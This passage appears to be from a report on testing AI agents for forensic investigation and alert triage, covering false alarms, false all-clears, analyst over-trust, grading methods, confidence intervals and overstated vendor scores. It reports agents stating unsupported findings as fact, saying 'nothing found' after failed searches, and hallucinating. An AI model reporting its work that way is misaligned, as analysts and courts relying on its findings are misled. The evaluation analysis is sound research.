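Anand and colleagues calculated the false positive rate on the investigation tasks by dividing the number of false alarms by the total number of log lines. When Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the OpTC logs for movement to other machines, it found 6 of 19 real instances and reported 33 false ones. Its false positive rate was only 0.05% because the logs had 61,121 lines, even though 85% of its reports were wrong.

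To find out why models raise false alarms, the researchers read the explanations for 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised. In 18 of them, the explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One harmless script had a name containing "login_keys", which GPT-5 mini took as a sign of password theft. A scheduled task called "clear_logs" also aroused suspicion. In 17 of the 19, the models cited the sequence of events, such as one program starting another.

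A program's unusual name is a reasonable lead, but it doesn't establish what the program does. A tester can check whether an agent relies too heavily on names by giving a harmless script on FIN-07 an alarming name and seeing whether the verdict changes. The tester can also give the attacker's program an ordinary name, since an agent that relies on names may miss it.

However, most false alarms were not shared. About 350 came from only one or two models. Some scenarios came both as raw logs and in a condensed format, and of the 75 false alarms on these, only one occurred with both formats. An error report for an agent should therefore include the format of the logs, as NIST's reports include the operating system that a tool ran on.

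### False all-clears and the people who rely on them

A false all-clear can do more harm than a false alarm, because it may end the investigation without getting an analyst's attention. In Tsegai and colleagues' experiment, the five common arrangements dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts after searches that returned no records. These dismissals were right 82% of the time, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might see no reason to change this behaviour, although it accounted for about a third of the attacks these arrangements missed.

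Asking the agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. In one arrangement, the model reviewed its verdict and could revise it. This corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and in most cases the agent changed its verdict without retrieving any new records. In another, the model wrote and answered questions to check its work. This corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 right ones wrong, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. These results are for GPT-4.1, and newer models may review their own work better, but they show that a step meant to mitigate errors needs its own test.

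Human review can fail too. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, a Microsoft study of one of its own products, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group of 52 worked without them. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so the researchers planted one in each analyst's queue by changing the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and adding a plausible reason adapted from a harmless email.

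Of the analysts who saw the false verdict, 46% accepted the malicious email as harmless, compared with 17% of the control group. This trial is probably the source of Antipov's claim that analysts who saw an AI verdict of "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those working without the AI. The trial's figures give a ratio of 2.7, and they apply to one planted error per analyst, not to the agent's ordinary performance.

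The same trust also prevented mistakes. When the agent correctly judged an email harmless, 86% of the analysts who saw its verdict agreed, while 65% of the control group recognised the email as harmless. The researchers had told the first group that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right. If that figure were right, showing analysts 100 such verdicts would lead to one or two more missed attacks and about 20 fewer false alarms.

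A better solution might be to tell analysts which "harmless" verdicts to doubt. The trial gave them one accuracy figure for all such verdicts. An agent could instead report that it dismissed an alert after three searches found nothing and another failed, and analysts could concentrate on cases like that. The trial did not test whether such a warning would make them more careful.

### Errors in the test

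Lyle's habit of looking first for a fault in the test was useful when 47 sectors differed, because the tool caused only eight of the differences. Tests of agents have more parts that can fail, including the answer key, the harness and the simulated network.

Anand and colleagues found that times in the official record of the OpTC attacks often differed by seconds from those in the logs. Three researchers therefore had to match the events by hand, using details such as file names and network addresses. An automatic grader that used the official times might have marked correct answers wrong.

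Labels can also be debatable. Four of the 19 shared false alarms concerned activity such as disabling a system integrity check, which one security team might investigate and another might ignore. Anand and colleagues kept DARPA's label of "benign", so the models lost marks for flagging it. Tsegai and colleagues looked for a similar problem in their own collection and found that three of their 225 attack alerts came from log lines identical to harmless ones, apart from the time and a process number. An agent could distinguish them only by the surrounding activity. Two of the three were among the 26 attacks that all five common arrangements missed, so this kind of ambiguity explains few of the failures.

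A fault can also make a test easier, as the revealing account names in the *Data Leakage Case* do. Anyone publishing a score should disclose such a fault, so that readers know which way it biased the result.

Testers need to look for faults in the test when an agent does well, as well as when it does badly. If they examine every missed attack for a fault but accept every success, they will mostly find faults that lowered the score, and correcting these will raise it. They could avoid this by checking a random sample of the answers marked correct just as carefully. When they find a fault, they should correct it for every agent and publish both the old and the new results.

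### An error report for FIN-07

An error report should accompany the findings and list what went wrong during the investigation and which of the agent's known errors might have affected it. The harness can fill in the tool failures and hashes automatically, which is safer than leaving them to the model. The known errors have to come from whoever tested the agent.

In the example below, an administrator switched off FIN-07 at 08:00, nobody was recording network traffic, and one search failed. Both the incident and the test results are invented.

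| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Agent version 3.2, with the same model, harness and tools as in the test report |
| Evidence examined | Disk image and event log of FIN-07. Hashes unchanged after the investigation |
| Evidence missing | Memory capture, because of the shutdown. Network capture, because nobody was recording. Records from other computers, because nobody supplied them |
| Tool failures | The search for deleted programs ran out of time twice. The agent did not complete it |
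| Warnings from tools | None |
| Clocks | Event log in universal time, one hour behind local time. All times in the report are local. Nobody checked FIN-07's clock before the shutdown |
| Searches that found nothing | Scheduled tasks other than the one from 02:21. This search covered current tasks but not deleted ones |
| Questions left open | Whether a copy of the payroll spreadsheet left the company. Whether the attacker reached other computers. Who used the clerk's account |
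| Known errors that may apply | Without a network capture, the agent stated as fact that a file had left the company in 3 of 20 test runs. After a failed search, it reported "nothing found" in 2 of 20 |
| Known faults in those tests | The first answer key had one login an hour early. The testers corrected it and regraded all the runs |
| Checks for a person to make | Repeat the failed search with another tool before reconnecting FIN-07. Ask the internet provider for connection records from around 02:40. Search other computers for logins from the same outside address |

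## From graded findings to a score

An error report like the one for FIN-07 helps the analyst on that case, but it is a poor way to compare two agents, and people usually want a number for that. NIST describes most of its test results in words, and Wickramasekara and colleagues built AutoDFBench 1.0 partly because such descriptions are hard to compare. To get a number from graded findings, someone has to decide what to count, what qualifies as a match with the answer key, and how many cases and runs to include.

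### Mulder's 45% and 95%

Evans has published scores for Mulder on NIST's *Data Leakage Case*. According to the project's page, *mulder*, the scorecard has 20 items from NIST's answer key. An item counts as a "full match" if the agent stated the exact fact in the key, such as a serial number, a file name or a time. It counts as a "detection" if the agent found at least related evidence. Evans ran each model three times, and the table gives the median with the range in parentheses.

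| Model in Mulder | Full match | Detection | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% (45–50) | 95% (90–95) | 10% (5–10) |
| Kimi K3 | 35% (35–50) | 90% (80–95) | 20% (20–25) |
| GLM-5 | 20% (20–25) | 75% (75–90) | 20% (10–25) |

With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent fully matched a median of nine items and detected a median of 19. So for about half of the items, it found something relevant but did not state the fact. That may be enough for an analyst who plans to continue the investigation by hand, but a lawyer who has to show that a particular USB stick was in the computer needs the serial number.

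The false positive figure can miss false claims, because Evans counts only those that the answer key contradicts. In the April run, Mulder reported that the employee had stolen documents from NASA, which would count only if something in the key contradicted it. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that Evans divided by the 20 items and not by the number of claims in the report. Suppose a report makes 40 claims, of which the key confirms 15, contradicts two and doesn't mention 23. The false positive rate would be 10% (2/20), but the share of false claims could be anywhere from 5% (2/40) to 63% (25/40). Someone would have to check the other 23 against the evidence to determine the actual share.

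The table also leaves out nine models that did badly. Three of them never got more than 5% of the items exactly right, and some of the others produced no usable report. The page lists all nine, so readers can see that the harness doesn't make every model useful. Evans published every report, log and scorecard for the three models in the table, so anyone who prefers another matching rule can regrade the runs. The scores come from version 1.5.2 of Mulder, though, and the project had reached version 1.5.11 by November 2026.

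### Three figures for Claude Opus 4.6

The choice of what to count matters even more in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026). Kumar is the chief executive of Simbian, a company that sells security agents. The agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and must flag the exact time of each malicious event. The tests cover 105 attack procedures recorded in a public collection, OTRF Security-Datasets. Software combines the recordings into 26 simulated campaigns, shifting the times and changing details such as computer names.

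To pass, a model must reach at least 50% recall on every tactic. Tactics are the attacker's goals, such as persistence or exfiltration, as listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. No model passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, reaching 50% on five of 13 tactics, while the other four models in the paper did not reach 50% on any. Sources give three different figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
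| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8% | The paper, which covers five models | Average share of malicious events that the model flagged correctly |
| 4.49% | Press accounts of a larger test with 11 models | Share of the flags that the model found |
| 46% | Simbian's press release | Share of attack evidence detected, averaged over the tactics |

The 3.8% and the 4.49% measure the same kind of thing and probably differ because of the larger set of runs. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives the 4.49% next to a "coverage score" of 0.46, evidently the 46% that Simbian announced. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports "46% success" with a pass mark of 50%, then quotes Kumar giving the score as 4.49% without explaining the difference. A reader could easily conclude that the model missed the pass mark by four points, when it fell short on eight of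 the 13 tactics.

Averaging over tactics can produce a gap like this. Suppose one tactic has 1,000 malicious events and another has ten, and an agent flags 20 of the 1,000 and nine of the ten. Its average over the two tactics is 46%, but it flagged only 2.9% of all malicious events.

That probably doesn't explain everything here. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the model scored 63% on its best tactic and 25% on Collection, apparently its worst. If the model had flagged at least a quarter of the events in every tactic, it would have flagged roughly a quarter or more of all events, not 4%. The coverage score therefore seems to count something larger than single events, perhaps whether the model found any trace of each attack step. One step can leave hundreds of log records. An agent that flags ten of 500 has found 2% of the events, but an analyst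 who reads those ten will know about the step. If this reading is right, the model noticed more of the attack than the 3.8% figure suggests, but documented less than 46% of it.

All three figures measure recall, so none of them shows how many harmless events the model flagged. The answer key comes from Sigma rules, a common format for detection rules, so an agent gets no credit for finding a malicious event that no rule matches. Simbian also says in its press release that it has reached "95% accuracy" for its customers with a more sophisticated harness. It doesn't define accuracy, so that number can't be reliably compared with the other three.

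### Weights and points

A combined score can hide a weakness too. Begimher and colleagues combine the share of attacks detected (*d*) and the share of false alarms rejected (*r*) into one score, 10*dr* / (9*r* + *d*). Their agent detected 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms, scoring about 0.94. They estimate that human analysts would score about 0.86. An agent that detected every attack but rejected only half of the false alarms would score 0.91, above the estimate for humans, although most security teams would find it exhausting to work with.

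Rankings can also depend on the choice of measure. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents three times on 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public investigation exercise by the software company Splunk. Questions are worth different numbers of points, and an agent that answers wrongly gets a hint that reduces the points it can still earn. Claude Opus 4.8 came first on points, with 93.9% against 91.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first on the share of correct answers, with 97.8% against 96.8%, a difference of one attempt in 93.

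### What counts as a match

Exact matching is the simplest way to compare a finding with the key. It suits hashes, file names and account names, but it rejects "2:14 am" when the key has "02:14". It therefore limits which questions a test can include. *CT0* (2026) reuses the questions from ExCyTIn-Bench but keeps only the 567 of 599 whose answers fit a fixed format.

Text overlap tolerates some variation in wording. Begimher and colleagues use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order and compares its length with theirs. A finding matches if the result is above 0.42. Suppose the key for FIN-07 has "someone used the clerk's account to copy the payroll file at 02:40", and two agents report the following:

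- "The clerk used her account to copy the payroll file at 02:40." This shares nine words of 12 with the key and scores 0.75, so it matches, although it accuses the wrong person.
- "At 02:40 an intruder logged in as the clerk took the payroll data." This is correct, but it shares only three words in order and scores about 0.24, so it fails.

A language model judge should handle both sentences better. Begimher and colleagues tried one first, but their human annotators often disagreed with its decisions. The researchers preferred ROUGE-L because it is fast and cheap and always gives the same result for the same input. It agreed with the annotators on 91.3% of findings. However, the researchers chose the threshold of 0.42 to maximize agreement with those annotations, so agreement on new reports may be lower.

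Other researchers have had better results with model judges. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even a small model graded science and general-knowledge answers almost as well as people did, provided it was given the correct answer. *SLR-Eval* (2026) compared model judges with two human reviewers on 852 criteria for software specifications. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared them with four annotators on 48 answers to mathematical and medical questions.

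| Study | Automatic grader | Agreement between people | Agreement between grader and people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begimher and colleagues | Text overlap | 94.2% | 91.3% |
| *SLR-Eval* | One model judge | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| *Are You Sure You're Sure?* | One model judge | 77.6% | 82.9%, with the majority |

The right-hand column is hard to interpret without the one beside it, because no grader can agree fully with people who disagree with each other. Cohen's kappa also corrects for agreement that happens by chance. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In *SLR-Eval*, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 58%, so the two reviewers' 89.6% becomes a kappa of (0.896 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.75. The single model judge's kappa was 0.74. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.94 between SecRespond's judges and one expert, but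 they used a version that penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements.

Neither model judge in the table graded investigation reports. Begimher and colleagues tried a judge on such reports but give no figure for how often it agreed with the annotators. In *SLS-Bench* (2026), another test close to forensic work, agents summarise incidents from logs and a judge rates each summary on a five-step scale from "mismatch" to "strong match". The judge did well on a small calibration set but was slightly too strict in the full benchmark, so the researchers added a second judge from another developer.

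The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, nearly all the judge's errors were rejections of answers that the annotators had accepted. If a judge wrongly rejects one correct finding in ten, an agent with 60 correct findings out of 100 will score 54. Two agents that lose the same share of correct findings will stay in the right order, but both scores will be too low. A test of the judge that reports only overall agreement with annotators doesn't show the direction of its errors.

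### Twenty items from one case

Mulder got nine of 20 items exactly right, but another 20 items of the same kind could easily have given seven or 11. A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. One common version is Wilson's interval. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

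The formula gives a range of about 26% to 66% for nine of 20. The table shows the ranges from the same formula for Mulder's other median scores and for a result from *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026). In that case study, 40 of the 42 evidence items that a model identified were correct.

| Result | Published share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
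| Mulder with Claude Opus 4.6, full match: 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |
| Mulder with Kimi K3, full match: 7 of 20 | 35% | 18–57% |
| Mulder with GLM-5, full match: 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |
| Mulder with Claude Opus 4.6, detection: 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Forensic case study: 40 of 42 | 95.24% | 84–99% |

The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 differ by two items, which is too few to establish that one is better. The case study reports scores to two decimal places, far more precision than 42 items can give.

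Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula is meant for independent items, and items from the same case are related. If Mulder fails to read the image of a USB stick, for example, it may lose every item about that stick. Statisticians estimate how many independent items a group is equivalent to with *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of items and *ρ* is the correlation between items in the same case. With a modest correlation of 0.2, Mulder's 20 items are equivalent to about four independent ones, and a thousand items from the same case would be equivalent to just under five. Nobody can measure *ρ* from a single case, so the real number is unknown, but more questions about Iaman Informant will not show how Mulder would do on a ransomware attack, which would take more cases.

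A test with several incidents can take this into account. *CT0* used 12 questions about each incident, 84 in all, and calculated the interval with a bootstrap. A program draws incidents at random, allowing repeats, until it has the same number as in the original test, and then recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Drawing whole incidents instead of single questions keeps related questions together, so the interval reflects how much incidents differ.

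The number of relevant cases can also be much smaller than the total. Turing's *Announcing CyberStrike* (2026) presents a benchmark with 200 security tasks, but only 12 concern forensics and incident response. An agent that passed six of those 12 would have an interval of 25% to 75%.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A perfect score should have a confidence interval too. Suppose an agent investigates ten independent cases and gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of ten successes is (1 − *f*)¹⁰. This chance stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 26%, so any failure rate below that is compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. In AuditBench, GPT-5 caught all five attacks on each set of logs, but five out of five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%.

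Showing that an agent rarely fails takes many cases. It takes 59 successes without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. For larger numbers of cases without a failure, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same upper limit. Small samples also leave uncertainty when failures do occur. In the invented error report for FIN-07, the agent made a certain mistake in 3 of 20 test runs, so by Wilson's formula the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

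### Average success and success on every run

Because agents vary between runs, testers repeat each case and summarise the results in at least three ways. The average is the chance that a single run succeeds. "Pass@*k*" is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and "pass^*k*" is the chance that all of them do. The table shows these values for an agent run six times on one case, with four of the runs drawn at random.

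| Successful runs, of 6 | Average | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measures the gap for current models. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four variants right in four runs each. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

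If failures were spread evenly over the questions, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The five models did better than that because their failures were concentrated on certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six of its runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. A second run may catch an occasional failure but won't help with a consistent one.

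These were single questions without tools, chosen because some model had already failed on them, so the gap may be a different size in investigations. But an investigation takes many steps, and each step gives an agent another chance to vary.

The figure a reader needs depends on the decision. A SOC that runs an agent once on each alert can use the average to estimate how many it will get right. In a court case, another examiner may repeat the investigation, so success on every run matters more. Success on at least one run is useful only if someone can tell which run was right. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a leaderboard for security agents, runs each challenge three times and keeps the best result. An agent that succeeds half the time would score about 88% under that rule, but about 13% if all three runs had to succeed.

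An agent's average score can be stable while its results on individual attacks vary. Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times over two weeks, and its scores had standard deviations of only one to three percentage points. The agent missed about 14 of 475 attacks per run, but the average doesn't show whether it missed the same ones each time. Publishing the number of runs in which the agent found each attack would show this.

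Repeating runs within one test session also can't reveal changes that happen between sessions. In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues repeated their tests of three GPT-5.6 models after OpenAI had verified their account. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the investigation questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8% of the points, and the other two models' scores fell by similar amounts. The researchers could not tell whether the verification, a change in OpenAI's systems or something else caused the drop. Anyone who had bought an agent based on the earlier score would have needed to run the test again to discover it.

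## Why scenarios built by an agent's makers overstate its reliability

In March 2026, Rob T. Lee of SANS Institute demonstrated an investigation agent at the RSA Conference, an annual security conference in San Francisco. The agent, which he calls Protocol SIFT, connects Claude Code to the SIFT Workstation. Lee typed "find evil", and according to SANS Institute, the agent produced a complete analysis of a compromised computer's C drive in 14 minutes and 27 seconds.

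This showed that an agent could choose forensic programs, run them and write up the results without a person giving it commands. The agent was also clearly fast, though it's unclear how much faster than a person. SANS Institute's *RSAC 2026 Conference Recap* (2026) gives three days as the time a human analyst would need for the same work, while the institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) gives a week or longer. Neither figure seems to come from timing a person on the same disk.

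The demonstration gives much less information about accuracy. Lee gave a similar talk at another conference that month, and Conference Intel's *SIFT* (2026), an outside summary of that talk, reports that the agent was 100% accurate on a system Lee had compromised himself. Lee knew what the agent should find because he had staged the break-in, but he had also built the harness, and no outsider seems to have graded the report. The system was certain to contain signs of an attack, so the test couldn't show what the agent would report about a clean one. One success in one attempt is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

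There may have been only one attempt. The accounts of both talks give exactly the same time, which suggests that Lee showed a single run twice. SANS Institute says both audiences watched the whole run in real time, but *The Deep Dive*, also from SANS Institute, describes a keynote with six minutes for each topic. The agent may have kept working while other people spoke, or Lee may have shown a shortened recording.

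In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Lee calls the agent unfinished and warns that the model sometimes guesses when it doesn't understand something. SANS Institute wrote in April that the agent "hallucinates more than the team would like". The institute also states that nobody has validated it for use as evidence in court. Nobody had lied about the agent, but someone who heard only "14 minutes" and "100% accuracy" would still have overestimated it.

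### The argument

The same thing can happen with a much larger test. The general argument is:

1. An agent's makers choose cases they have thought of, so the test shares the agent's blind spots.
2. They tune the agent on those cases.
3. They supply evidence that contains the answer.
4. They leave out ordinary noise and benign cases.
5. They grade the results and choose which run to show.
6. Each of these raises the agent's score above what it would get on a stranger's cases.
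7. Therefore the score overstates the agent's reliability.

Even a careful developer can't build a scenario around an attack they have never thought of. Makers can avoid the other practices, and some do, so the argument is stronger against some tests than others.

### Blind spots and tuning

Suppose there are 20 ways to make a program restart on a computer like FIN-07, and an agent's makers know 14 of them. They write the agent's instructions around those 14 and build a test case for each. The agent finds 13, so it scores 93%. If it also missed the six methods its makers didn't know about, it would score 65% on all 20. Another hundred test cases built from the same 14 methods wouldn't reveal those six misses.

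The example probably exaggerates the problem for agents built on language models. A model is trained on far more material than its makers have read, so it might recognise some of the other six methods without instructions. But instructions can also narrow a search, as the investigation routine seems to have done for GLM-5.1 on two of SecRespond's hosts.

Tuning means running the agent, studying its failures, changing the instructions or the harness, and running it again. Some changes make the agent better at investigating in general, while others help only with the case that prompted them, but both kinds raise the score on the makers' test. According to Conference Intel's *Breaking BOTS* (2026), one developer's agent scored 56% on Splunk's Boss of the SOC exercise before any work on its prompts and eventually reached 100%. The last improvement was to have the agent investigate fully before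 it saw any questions, which would probably help on other cases too. But only a new exercise could show how much of the 44-point gain carries over to other cases.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, measured the effect of a similar practice in intrusion detection. They studied detectors that turn a computer's activity into a graph of programs, files and network connections, then flag suspicious points in it. Developers save several versions of such a detector during training. If they choose the one that does best on the test, they have used the test's answers to build the detector. Moon and colleagues inspected the code of nine published detectors and found that four used test answers to choose a version or a setting, four did not, and one was unclear.

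The researchers then trained four detector configurations 40 times each and compared two ways of choosing a version. Taking the last version instead of the one with the best test score lowered the average result by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not change the ranking of the configurations. The inflated scores were therefore good enough for picking the best configuration, but not for estimating how well it worked. These detectors are not language-model agents, so the size of the effect may differ for agents.

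### Evidence that contains the answer

A maker who plants a trace for the agent to find usually checks that the trace is there. This makes it possible to grade the case but also removes a common difficulty of real investigations, where the decisive record may have disappeared before anyone looked for it.

Benign cases have a similar problem. For SIR-Bench, Begimher and colleagues wanted harmless activity that looked suspicious enough to raise an alert but was "definitively benign upon investigation", so they made sure that each case contained clear evidence of an innocent purpose. In a real company, an administrator may log in from a hotel without telling anyone, and nothing in the logs may explain the strange login. An agent that does well when the logs contain the explanation could do much worse when they don't. Makers could test this by including unexplained cases and accepting "inconclusive"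 as the correct answer.

The evidence can also give away the answer by accident. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, showed this with two detectors of malicious Android apps. They first trained and tested the detectors on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. When they repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play, the share of malicious apps caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for one detector and from 88.3% to 73.4% for the other. The first detector's overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. One of the best indicators of a harmless app had been the address play.google.com, so the detectors had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

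### The same incidents with more noise

*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, August 2026) tested the premise about noise directly by giving an agent the same incident with different amounts of irrelevant material. It used three versions of each of 23 attacks from three public collections, including the eight on Alpine Ski House. The clean version contains the core evidence of the attack, the noisy version adds some harmless or distracting records, and the raw version includes a wider stretch of the original records. In one attack on a web server, the agent gets two records in the clean version, 14 in the noisy version and 258 in the raw version.

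The agent has to list the attacker's steps in order and cite records for each. The grounding score is the F1 score of the cited records against the answer key, averaged over the steps that the grader could match to the key. The table gives the scores for clean and raw evidence.

| Model | Attacks of 2–5 steps, clean → raw | 6–15 steps, clean → raw | 16 or more steps, clean → raw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
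| GPT-5.5 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.92 → 0.54 | 0.88 → 0.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.72 → 0.48 | 0.75 → 0.52 | 0.84 → 0.68 |
| GLM-5.2 with reasoning switched on | 0.81 → 0.49 | 0.84 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 → 0.44 | 0.85 → 0.64 | 0.80 → 0.58 |
| Qwen-3-32b | 0.53 → 0.16 | 0.79 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| Llama4-17b-Scout | 0.73 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.39 → 0.42 |

The score fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was Llama4-17b-Scout on the longest attacks, where it scored poorly on both versions. The size of the fall varied a lot. GPT-5.5 lost 0.38 on medium-length attacks but only 0.11 on the longest ones. More noise didn't always lower the score. On medium-length attacks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.57 on the noisy version and 0.64 on the raw one.

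On the medium-length attacks, GPT-5.5's searches returned at least one relevant record for every step when the evidence was clean, and for 92% of steps when it was raw. Its accuracy in ordering the steps fell only from 0.96 to 0.91. The model therefore still found evidence of most of the attack, but it cited the wrong records or an incomplete set. This would have caused more trouble for an analyst checking its report against the evidence than for one who only read its account of the attack.

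Each version had only about six medium-length attacks, and each model investigated each attack once, so the exact numbers could easily change in a repeat. Some of the fall may also come from gaps in the answer key. Liu and colleagues note that the raw versions may contain relevant records that nobody labelled, and an agent loses marks for correctly citing one.

Even the raw versions are easier than a real search. The researchers built them around the known attack evidence, so the agent never has to find the right hour in a month of logs. In one collection, they kept a window of 80 records around that evidence. Every case is also an attack. Even with this help, the best configuration got only 39.6% of the 849 steps through every stage of the grading, from finding the evidence to putting the steps in order. A maker who tested an agent only on something like the clean versions would probably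 see it score well above what it could achieve in a company's own logs.

### One team, 794 cases

SIR-Bench is a good test of the whole argument because one team at Amazon Web Services built the agent, the cases and the grading. The team started with 129 incident patterns from the company's security response records. For each pattern, it set up a similar cloud environment, carried out the attack or the harmless activity, and kept the logs. A language model then wrote variations, bringing the total to 794 cases.

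The team avoided several of the practices in the argument. The patterns come from real incidents, so they don't depend entirely on what the developers could imagine, and 319 of the cases are benign. A second engineer reviewed every answer, and engineers rejected about 15% of the model's variations because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence. The published scores are averages of ten runs. Begimher and colleagues also published unfavorable results, including the agent's 41.9% coverage of findings that required searching beyond the alert.

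Security response records contain only incidents that somebody noticed, so an attack that escaped the company's detection could not become a pattern. Begimher and colleagues also don't name the model that wrote the variations or the one inside the agent. If they are the same or closely related, the variations may favour techniques that the agent already recognises.

The evidence also came mainly from CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in a cloud account, which doesn't record what programs do inside a machine. In the cases about malicious files, the agent still recognised 96.3% of the attacks, but it covered only 18.0% of the findings that required searching and rejected only 47.8% of the false alarms. The team attributes this weakness to the missing logs. That is plausible, but the engineers were supposed to have removed any finding that the available evidence couldn't support.

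The published tables also contain errors that a reader can find by arithmetic. Overall coverage is given as 41.9%, the same as in the best of the four attack categories. The other three range from 18.0% to 35.7%, so the overall average must be lower than 41.9%. Weighting the categories by their number of attack cases gives about 34%. A similar calculation shows the agent rejecting about 69% of false alarms, not the reported 73.4%. It isn't clear which figures are wrong, and the team may simply have combined results from different versions of the test. A grader outside the team might well have caught these errors.

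### When attacks are rare

In SIR-Bench, 60% of the cases are attacks. This mix doesn't affect the detection rate or the rejection rate, but it greatly affects how often the agent is right when it reports an attack. The agent reported 461 of the 475 attacks and wrongly reported 85 of the 319 benign cases as attacks, so 84% of its 546 attack reports were right.

For any other mix, let *π* be the share of alerts that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks detected, and *r* the share of false alarms rejected. The share of attack verdicts that are right is then

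*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose one alert in 100 is an attack. In 10,000 alerts, the agent detects 97 of the 100 attacks and wrongly reports 26.6% of the 9,900 harmless alerts as attacks, or about 2,633. Only 97 of its roughly 2,730 attack verdicts are right, about 4%. The table also includes the mix in Tsegai and colleagues' collection, where 225 of the 1,247 alerts were part of an attack.

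| Share of alerts that are attacks | Attack verdicts that are right | False alarms per attack caught | Dismissals that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, as in SIR-Bench | 84% | 0.2 | 94% |
| 18%, as in Tsegai and colleagues' collection | 45% | 1.2 | 99% |
| 1% | 4% | 27 | 99.96% |

This calculation assumes both rates would stay the same at another company, which is uncertain. If the agent rejects only 69% of false alarms, as the category results imply, the 4% falls to 3%.

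Failing to account for this is known as the base rate fallacy, and it can mislead the makers of much better systems. In Arp and colleagues' example, a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. If there are 100 harmless events for every attack, it raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

The agent could still be useful at the company where only 4% of its attack verdicts are right. It would dismiss about 7,270 of the 10,000 alerts, including only three real attacks, so analysts would have 73% fewer alerts to examine. Human analysts might do no better. Begimher and colleagues estimate that people detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. At the midpoints of those ranges, about 3% of analysts' attack verdicts would be right on the same mix of alerts. But it would be dangerous to treat the agent's attack verdicts as reliable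 enough to act on. If the company let the agent automatically disconnect every machine it judged compromised, the agent would disconnect 27 healthy machines for each compromised one.

### Why 794 variants are not 794 cases

Each of the 129 patterns averages about six variants. The model changed names, regions and times, and sometimes the technique, but it was supposed to preserve the meaning of the attack. Suppose FIN-07 were one of the patterns. The variants might have a different clerk, a different file and a login at 03:40, but if the agent doesn't know how to look for a second scheduled task, it will probably miss it in all six. Six failures, or six successes, would provide hardly more information than one.

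The correction that reduced Mulder's 20 related items to about four also applies to the variants within each pattern. If the correlation between variants is 0.2, the 794 cases are equivalent to about 390 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 220, and if all variants of a pattern had the same result, they would be equivalent to 129. Begimher and colleagues don't publish the correlation, so the effective number of independent cases is unknown. Repeating the test ten times doesn't increase that number, because the patterns stay the same.

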